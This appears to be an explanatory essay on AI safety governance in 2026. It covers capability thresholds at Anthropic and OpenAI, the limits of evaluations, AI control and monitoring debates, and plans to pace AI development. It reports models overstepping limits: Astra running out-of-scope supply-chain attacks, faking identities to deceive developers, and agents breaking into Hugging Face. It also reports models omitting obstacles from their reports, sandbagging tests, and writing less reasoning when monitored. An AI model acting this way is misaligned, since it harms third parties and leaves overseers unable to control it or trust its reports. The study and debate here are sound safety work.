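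### Thresholds the company can rewrite

Companies also decide what their thresholds mean. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for novel weapons (CB-2). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company policies, records a change to CB-2. The earlier wording described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance.

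The new wording is easier to test, because testers can compare a model with named kinds of expert. It also seems harder to meet, because a model might greatly speed up a team of good specialists without being able to replace the best in the world. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Under the earlier wording, that level of help might have been enough to cross the threshold.

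A test can also lose its value because models become too good at it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, describes a task in which the model had to make a program run faster. The threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold in one set-up. The task could therefore no longer show that the model was incapable of autonomous AI research, and Anthropic's judgement on that point rested mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

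Anthropic has since relied partly on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. This is sensible if Anthropic judged the stronger model correctly, but an error in that judgment would also affect the assessment of every weaker model compared with it.

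### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

This method suits cyberattacks better than biological attacks. Chin points out that a cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital world, in principle without human involvement. Testers can therefore watch a model attempt the whole attack on a simulated network, whereas biologists have to rely on proxies.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

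- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a complete new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

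OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

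OpenAI then had to guard against both criminals using the model and the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second risk can arise inside the company, before any customer has access, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for internal use as well as for release. These include encrypting copies of the model, monitoring all work in which it uses tools, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before employees can use it widely.

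OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks by criminals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past these refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts and teams that look for abuse afterwards. It released Astra on 3 September but restricted its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and plans to follow with an access programme for defenders.

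Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity and interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Overly broad restrictions hurt defenders most, because they look for the same flaws as attackers. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's maker then began to repair. OpenAI rated that model Critical too and offered it only to selected security teams and partners. A targeted safeguard of this kind can keep much of the benefit to defenders. A halt that prevented the development of both models would have lost that benefit, though it would also have kept the models from attackers.

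OpenAI's threshold led to delays and new protections. But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged when Astra met it and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. The rule also didn't require OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level. Someone who fears particular attacks can accept a dangerous model behind adequate safeguards, but someone who expects catastrophe by default will mainly notice that OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months.

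At that speed, safeguards are hard to prepare in advance. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest version, succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. September's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished.

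Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the result's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, AISI had misjudged by months or more how long its own test would remain unsolved, and a developer that relies on such forecasts could introduce its safeguards too late.

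### The release that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its first Critical model, in the year's best-known case of a company withholding a release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users. OpenAI based the decision on the model's behaviour rather than on a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do.

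The decision is evidence against the idea that companies will release anything they can build. Hobbhahn had thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily, but OpenAI gave up a planned product while competing closely with Anthropic. OpenAI lost less than two months, however, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

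Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes tighter default restrictions on GPT-6.2's help with cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would hinder some legitimate research and that the model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems but, like every other model, failed the 15 hardest challenges. It also omitted obstacles from reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Poor reporting was one reason the previous release was stopped, but OpenAI evidently did not treat every decline in reporting as a reason to stop the next one. A published threshold for behaviour would have made the two decisions easier to compare.

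### Two tests of the same model

OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the company gave each model extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier targets in the test equipment that the model could attack to cheat. Others checked whether the model would try to get around a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer or a warning such as a denial of access.

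AISI ran a different kind of test before the release, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI gave the models a security task in a simulation and checked whether they attacked software outside the task's scope. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

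| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted targets (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around the safety reviewer (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks like the safer model in the first three rows but the less safe one in the last. Part of the difference may come from skill, since a model must be both willing and able to complete such an attack, and Astra is much more able. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. It sometimes asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and took that as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions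 to say that only certain local systems were in scope, complete attacks still happened, but only occasionally.

Both sets of results can be accurate, because each concerns one kind of temptation. Six days after the release, OpenAI clarified in its system card that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Anyone relying on a threshold based on one of the tests would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about the others.

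### Models that recognise tests

All these results could mislead if a model knows it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test of its character may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and one that recognises a test of dangerous ability may deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI named this problem as the main limitation of its supply-chain result, since Astra might have acted differently if it had seen no signs of a simulation. The result could understate or overstate how readily Astra would attack, because a model might also attack more freely when it thinks nothing is real.

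The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's earlier *Safety overview* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when told to, and that the model's written reasoning gave monitors less warning than its predecessor's. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors.

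In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model sandbagged on biology. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since September, and some scores fell. Of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back, consciously or not. Different groups use different questions, and scores vary by chance, so the pattern is suggestive at most. The possibility of sandbagging still matters for the threshold, because OpenAI puts the model at High for biology and is only beginning to prepare for Critical.

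A model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 1 percent of the time under those conditions. But if it recognised 270 of the trials as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises to about 10 percent. Testers who don't know how many trials the model recognised can't calculate this limit.

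Sandbagging especially worries people with the default-catastrophe view because it makes evaluations least reliable for the models they fear most. A model that doesn't know it is being tested can't deliberately fail a chemistry test, but a scheming model has a reason to fail that test and to pass a test for scheming. People with the specific-stories view can reply that most of the paths to catastrophe they list don't require a scheming AI. A model that simply answers a criminal's questions has no motive to hide its knowledge from testers, so tests for misuse should stay informative for longer than tests for misalignment.

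### Paths that nobody wrote down

AISI based its supply-chain test partly on earlier incidents, and considers this a valuable method that it can greatly expand. But it says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent, open question. OpenAI also designed its test with planted targets after an incident. During a cyber evaluation in July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations, because a contractor's misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. The usual threat models for cyberattack start with a malicious user, but in these cases the harm arose from the tests themselves, with no malicious user involved.

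Developers can add such paths once they know of them, and can try to imagine others. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has written threat models for AI that improves AI. In one, a research agent alters test results or training data in ways that look like ordinary work, and the damage appears only in later models. In another, an agent obtains passwords or a copy of a model and runs without permission. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. The tests for that level include finding the cause of a failed experiment and training a small language model faster. They measure how much a model could contribute to research, but not whether it would sabotage that research.

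Chin considers a harder case, a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence. People who warn of this usually don't spell out the physical steps, because they present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. Chin takes the missing steps from a fictional scenario in which the AI makes biological weapons and drones. Almost all the measures that fit this path apply at its beginning, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Here the specific-stories method leads to much the same recommendation as MIRI's, though only once a model approaches a threshold. Chin also notes that each diagram shows a single scenario and assigns no probabilities, so nobody can add up the diagrams to estimate the total risk.

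The benefit of targeted safeguards therefore depends on how much of the total risk comes from the listed paths. Suppose that safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk on every listed path and that the risks are small enough to add together. If the list contains 80 percent of the total risk, 28 percent of the original risk remains. If it contains only 30 percent, 73 percent remains, and even perfect safeguards would leave 70 percent. Finding one large missing path would then help more than any improvement to the existing safeguards. Each of the 2026 incidents added an entry to the list, but we can't tell from them how many entries are still missing.

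## AI control and monitoring, and the dispute over their value

Evaluations become less reliable once a model might deliberately pass or fail them. AI control responds to this problem with safety measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI is misaligned and tries to subvert those measures. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from the research non-profit Redwood Research, compares control to corporate security. A company can't be sure that none of its employees is a spy, so it limits the harm that a few spies could do. A developer can treat its own AI the same way.

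Alignment work tries to make sure that a model isn't scheming. Control work tries to make sure that a model wouldn't succeed if it were scheming, so scheming leads to catastrophe only if both kinds of work fail.

Control also depends on a model's capabilities, which are easier to test than its goals. Developers can have a team look for weaknesses that a scheming model might exploit. If capable people with more time and information than the model find nothing, the model probably won't either. Redwood Research thinks companies could do this without a scientific breakthrough. But if a test puts the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe below 1 percent, Redwood estimates that the true chance is roughly 5 to 20 percent, because the test may be flawed.

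Control also succeeds if developers catch the AI before it does serious damage. Redwood Research expects that a clear case of this would make companies far more likely to shut their systems down until they had a credible solution. What happened in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that, since OpenAI released a more capable model, with stronger safeguards, less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But those agents broke the rules of one test, which is less alarming than plotting to seize power, so a clearer case might have a larger effect.

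### The systems that control is for

Redwood Research intends control for "transformatively useful" AI and doesn't expect it to work for arbitrarily powerful AI. Transformatively useful systems could substantially reduce the risk from later, more powerful ones, probably by speeding up research by a large factor, perhaps 30. They would be very dangerous without safeguards, because the planning and programming skills of a good researcher would also help an AI escape and gain influence. Redwood Research argues that these systems will arrive before AIs that nobody can control. In the meantime, people could get valuable safety research from systems they don't trust.

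This period ends when the strongest AIs become too capable for humans and weaker, trusted AIs to check their work. Developers would then have to rely on alignment or another method that works on more capable AIs. Redwood Research warns that a company moving as fast as possible might reach that point less than a year after building its first transformatively useful AI.

A year would be too short in Redwood Research's own example. A hypothetical company needs three months to set up its safety measures, and then has to do research that would take 30 years without AI. If AI makes the research 30 times faster, it takes one year, for a total of 15 months, so the company would have to delay more powerful systems by at least a few months. Redwood Research accepts this and hopes for a delay of a few years.

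The period in which control works could also be shorter if early systems are far better than humans at a few dangerous skills, such as hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. Redwood Research thought this unlikely because such skills usually improve along with general ability. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models were becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. His remark suggests that hacking will be among the first skills to cause trouble. It doesn't refute Redwood Research's argument, which was about more extreme actions that a team of people couldn't devise or understand even after months of work.

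Control appeals most to people who think scheming by early powerful AI is one of the main paths to catastrophe. They can say which AI would cause the harm and what it would have to do, such as escape or sabotage safety research. They can then protect against those actions without knowing why the AI would take them, and still use the AI for valuable work. People with the default-catastrophe view may also support control, but they usually see it as protection for a short period before the main danger.

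### Research that looks right and is wrong

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this objection in January 2025. He thought 2 to 20 percent was a sensible estimate of the chance that an early AI schemes successfully. But he thinks this is a small share of the total risk, because superintelligence is much more dangerous and people currently have no idea how to align it. In his view, the main task of early AI is to help solve that problem, and the main danger is that it will fail to do so.

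In the path Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks an AI of roughly human ability how to align superintelligence. The AI isn't hiding anything, but it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first and is wrong. The researchers can't check the answer by building a superintelligence, because a mistake could kill everyone, and they don't understand the subject well enough to find the error by reasoning. They adopt the false solution, let the AI improve itself, and discover the mistake too late or never. Wentworth compares this to an AI-generated picture of a baby peacock with a fanned-out tail, which looks convincing to anyone who has never seen a real one.

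Training can make the problem worse. If people reward answers that convince them but can't tell which are correct, an AI learns to exploit their biases, for instance by assuring a team that the team's favourite idea will work. Wentworth points out that AI already does best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people can easily check the answers.

Control would not prevent any of this, because the AI is not trying to subvert anything. It also would not help in cases where managers never asked for alignment research, or where a large company implemented a simplified version of a good solution. Control could even do harm if evidence that an AI wasn't scheming persuaded people that its research was right. Adding generations of AI between the early systems and superintelligence doesn't remove the difficulty, since each generation has to help align the next. If each of five such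 steps had a 90 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

Wentworth thinks superintelligence is dangerous by default, but he argues here by comparing particular paths. Someone who holds the specific-stories view could accept his comparison and conclude that researchers should work on checking AI-written research.

### The case for a fifth of the effort

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, replied that Wentworth had described the main limits of control reasonably well. But he was not convinced that control should receive less than about 20 percent of AI safety research effort. He thought that keeping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research would reduce risk in many circumstances. He admitted that he had not justified a detailed estimate, partly because that would require forecasting how companies would behave. For example, an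 escaped AI might drive developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided building.

Wentworth argued mainly that success at control would achieve little. Even if he is right about the size of each risk, how much effort control deserves also depends on how much progress researchers can make. Redwood Research considers control much more tractable than alignment for reducing the risk from scheming over the next several years.

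Shlegeris also thinks false solutions will be much harder to detect if the AI is scheming as well. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, but agrees that getting it out of an honest AI is a separate problem. Wentworth answered that scheming may not happen by default at that level, or may be easy enough to detect by reading the AI's written reasoning. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found where they disagreed but had not argued it out. He expected scheming by early AI to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expected the opposite.

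### A model with two phases

A commenter on Wentworth's post put numbers on his argument and reached a different conclusion. In the commenter's model, early AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and superintelligence has a 99 percent chance if humanity survives early AI. The chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent.

The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would halve the early risk from 10 to 5 percent, and that the same amount spent on alignment would cut the later risk from 99 to 98 percent. Without either, the chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. Spending on control raises it to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and spending on alignment raises it to 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. Alignment therefore adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control does, as Wentworth would expect.

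The ranking may change if superintelligence is less dangerous. If the later risk is 20 percent, the chance of survival starts at 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and control raises it to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If a billion dollars of alignment research still removes one percentage point of the later risk, it raises the chance of survival only to 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.729, so control adds more than four times as much.

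But the commenter chose the original figures by assuming that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of survival in either phase. When the later risk is 99 percent, doubling the odds lowers it by only about one percentage point. When the later risk is 20 percent, doubling the odds from 4:1 to 8:1 lowers it to about 11 percent. On this assumption, alignment is still the better investment, but it adds only twice as much as control.

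| Chance of survival | Later risk 99% | Later risk 20%, alignment removes one point | Later risk 20%, alignment doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A billion dollars on control | 0.0095 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A billion dollars on alignment | 0.018 | 0.729 | 0.80 |

If alignment spending always removes one percentage point of later risk, control is the better choice when that risk is below about 82 percent. If alignment spending doubles the odds, control is better only when the later risk is below about 10 percent. Many people's estimates fall between these figures. On a Redwood Research podcast, the organization's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 percent. If the early risk is 10 percent, his estimate implies a later risk of about 28 percent. People who share his estimate would need to know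 how much alignment spending reduces the later risk before they could rank it against control.

The commenter still thought both fields deserved billions of dollars. Even in the pessimistic case, control raises the chance of survival by 0.0005. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, that saves 4 million lives on average, at a cost of $250 each, so both investments are worth making unless catastrophe is certain. This is a good argument for more funding, but it doesn't settle how a limited number of researchers should divide their time.

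The model also assumes that control has no effect on the later phase, which both Wentworth and Shlegeris have reason to reject. If control also prevented sabotage of safety research, and so raised the chance of surviving superintelligence from 1 to 1.9 percent, it would do as much good as the spending on alignment. But if it made people overconfident, and so lowered that chance to just under 0.95 percent, it would do no good. When survival depends almost entirely on the later phase, these small side effects matter more than the direct benefit.

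### Control without a delay

Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher in the discussion, objected that companies would also use controlled AI to build superintelligence faster. Suppose alignment needs 30 more years of research and superintelligence needs 10. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes three years and superintelligence takes one, so superintelligence still comes first. Bushnaq would have been happier if supporters of control had included a pause in superintelligence development in their strategy.

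Control could also make a pause shorter. By the same figures, alignment would need 20 years to catch up without help from AI, but only two years with it. Governments might find a two-year delay to superintelligence much easier to accept, and some plans for slowing AI development use controlled AI in this way.

Shlegeris replied that control was never meant to be a complete plan, and that Redwood Research had already advised companies to delay building wildly superintelligent AI while weaker systems could solve the most important problems. It had also suggested that regulation or an international agreement could require effective control. He thought Bushnaq's objection applied to almost anything that gives developers more options. The objection does apply that broadly, but a delay is still necessary, and Redwood Research's own 15-month example requires one.

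The forecaster Eli Lifland suggested that control might help safety research more than other research. A scheming AI has a particular reason to do bad safety work, and people would notice bad capabilities work sooner because progress there is easier to measure. Bushnaq was not persuaded, because a more powerful successor could threaten the scheming AI as well as humanity, and the AI might therefore want to sabotage capabilities research too.

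Control could also affect how willing governments and companies are to slow down. One commenter, Cody Rushing, thought that AIs under control could help produce convincing evidence of the danger. Seth Herd worried that control would instead prevent the small disasters that might alarm people, leaving them unprepared for an AI that could defeat the controls. Shlegeris answered that control might also let developers catch AIs that were trying to do harm. Herd's concern is serious only if people learn less from attempts that developers stop than from actual disasters. Companies can reduce that difference by publishing the attempts they catch.

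### Layered audits

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 proposal from Anthropic, describes another way to use imperfect safety measures. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Under the proposal, developers audit a model for misalignment with many methods at once, including studies of its internal workings and tests of its behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic did something similar with Claude 3.7. It found early versions cheating on programming tasks and partly corrected the problem by adjusting the training.

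Control is meant to keep people safe from a model that remains misaligned, whereas the bumpers are meant to lead to an aligned model. Anthropic hypothesizes that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts and that the resulting model will very likely be aligned. It considers aligning a roughly human-level model achievable but not trivial, and doubts that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work.

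Anthropic thinks no single method of detecting misalignment would be reliable enough, but half a dozen good ones together would be. If each of six independent methods missed 30 percent of misaligned models, fewer than one such model in a thousand would get past all six. Methods that shared a blind spot would do much worse. Retraining a model until it passes also weakens the audits, because developers may end up selecting a model that can evade them. Anthropic thinks it may be able to repeat the cycle of retraining and auditing thousands of times with excellent, varied methods, but perhaps only a handful of times with two or three.

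The harder alignment is, the more likely it is that a model that passes an audit is misaligned, so the same result can reassure an optimist and leave a pessimist worried. Suppose an audit passes every aligned model and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, then a model that passes has a 9 percent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the chance is 66 percent.

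Anthropic says that its approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and that its assumptions will probably start to fail for substantially superhuman AI. It expects human-level systems to be doing much of the safety research by then. People would still have to judge whether that research was right, and Wentworth expects that judgment to go wrong.

### Reading a model's reasoning

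Both control and audits work better if people can read how a model reasons. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Another AI can search this text for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations, called such monitoring a unique but imperfect opportunity for AI safety. Pachocki and Shlegeris were among those researchers. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

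Schulz (2025) proposed using such monitoring in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer would have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that monitors can detect any dangerous abilities it gains by writing it out.

Both claims have become harder to support. In March 2026, models seemed unable to disguise their reasoning even when researchers asked them to change it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking changed its reasoning as asked only 0.3 percent of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI found this low rate encouraging. An earlier model, told not to use a certain word, noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

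Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 60.9 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These figures are for shorter reasoning, which is easier for models to control, so they are not directly comparable with the March result. But measured the same way, the increase from GPT-5.5 to Astra is large. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that in one test, Astra wrote less of its reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring the text.

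OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better or that monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other alignment tests make the first explanation more likely but don't rule out the second.

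Pachocki described chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and wrote that its ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. OpenAI had tried not to train the reasoning itself, so that models would have no incentive to hide bad intentions.
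- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

Press reports also claimed that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that lets a model repeat internal processing before it writes anything. Pachocki called the first of these reports confused. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

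### How well monitoring still works

Monitors can still catch a good deal, especially when they also look at actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that checks a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and alerts people when something seems wrong. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about that incident when it built the system, so a case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

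Seeing more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help the monitor, however. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19 percent of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or report how many records the test covered. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. The monitor may also have accepted plausible excuses in the reasoning. In other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the monitor would otherwise have missed, so developers need to test each combination of monitor and model.

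Outside researchers will soon examine some of these questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, will send a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one claim they will test is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its published reports, but not findings that are simply unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that the evaluators will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's head had promised.

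### What each side concludes from Astra

People who favour AI control can treat Astra as a reason to improve control methods. They can ask companies to keep models' reasoning readable and to develop monitors that use a model's internal activity as well as its words. Pachocki supports such research, but he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards.

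Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. After OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, he wrote that such monitoring had, or would soon have, little value where it matters most. He accepted that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Someone with the default-catastrophe view would see a safeguard that weakens as models improve as a reason to stop AI development before the safeguard fails.

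Astra also weakens part of Wentworth's argument. He thought scheming by early AI would be a minor problem partly because simply reading the chain of thought might still work well enough. If it doesn't, scheming accounts for more of the risk than he assumed, and control becomes both more important and more difficult. But his main objection stands, because an AI that makes an honest mistake about how to align superintelligence has no bad intentions for a monitor to find.

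## Plans to slow AI development without banning superintelligence

AI control lets developers use systems they don't trust, but Redwood Research's example still requires a delay of at least a few months before anyone builds more powerful ones. Such a delay depends on political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to give up to reduce the risk from AI. People who agree about the danger may recommend different plans because they expect different amounts of political will. Many plans between halting AI development and continuing it unchanged rely on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can catch up.

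### Five plans for five levels of political will

Greenblatt (2025) described five plans, A through E, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Each successive plan requires less political will and leaves less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What people do with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop more powerful AI slowly |
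| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Make a focused effort on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand off quickly to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little | Use limited computing power to get research out of AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

In a handoff, people let AI systems take over the remaining safety work and eventually much else. Greenblatt expects that a company following Plan C might have to improvise its handoff.

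He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Alignment is equally hard in both cases, so he evidently thinks the outcome depends mostly on how much time and effort people put in. Someone who expected a 95 percent chance of takeover even after ten years of careful work would see little difference between the five plans, and would want a different plan that gains much more than ten years.

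Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that Plans C and D together cover 60 percent of likely futures, and that good safety teams could cut the risk in those futures by 5 percentage points. Their work would then lower the total risk by an average of 3 points. A political campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A by at least 4.4 points to do as much, even if Plan A always replaced Plan E, the worst case. Greenblatt wrote in October 2025, before the incidents of 2026 drew more attention from governments and the public, so a campaign may achieve more now.

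### A ten-year delay in detail

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a long scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and their co-authors present it as a recommendation and not a prediction, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. They worked through the plan step by step to avoid relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that each can verify, which delays superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have created it in 2030. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recommends reading the scenario, partly because its authors have a strong record as forecasters, but doesn't endorse the plan.

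AI research continues during the delay, but the aim is for alignment research to advance faster than AI in general. Governments try to slow the discovery of better algorithms while computing power keeps growing, so most of the remaining progress comes from additional chips. Researchers must make their ideas public, which lets outsiders examine the risks.

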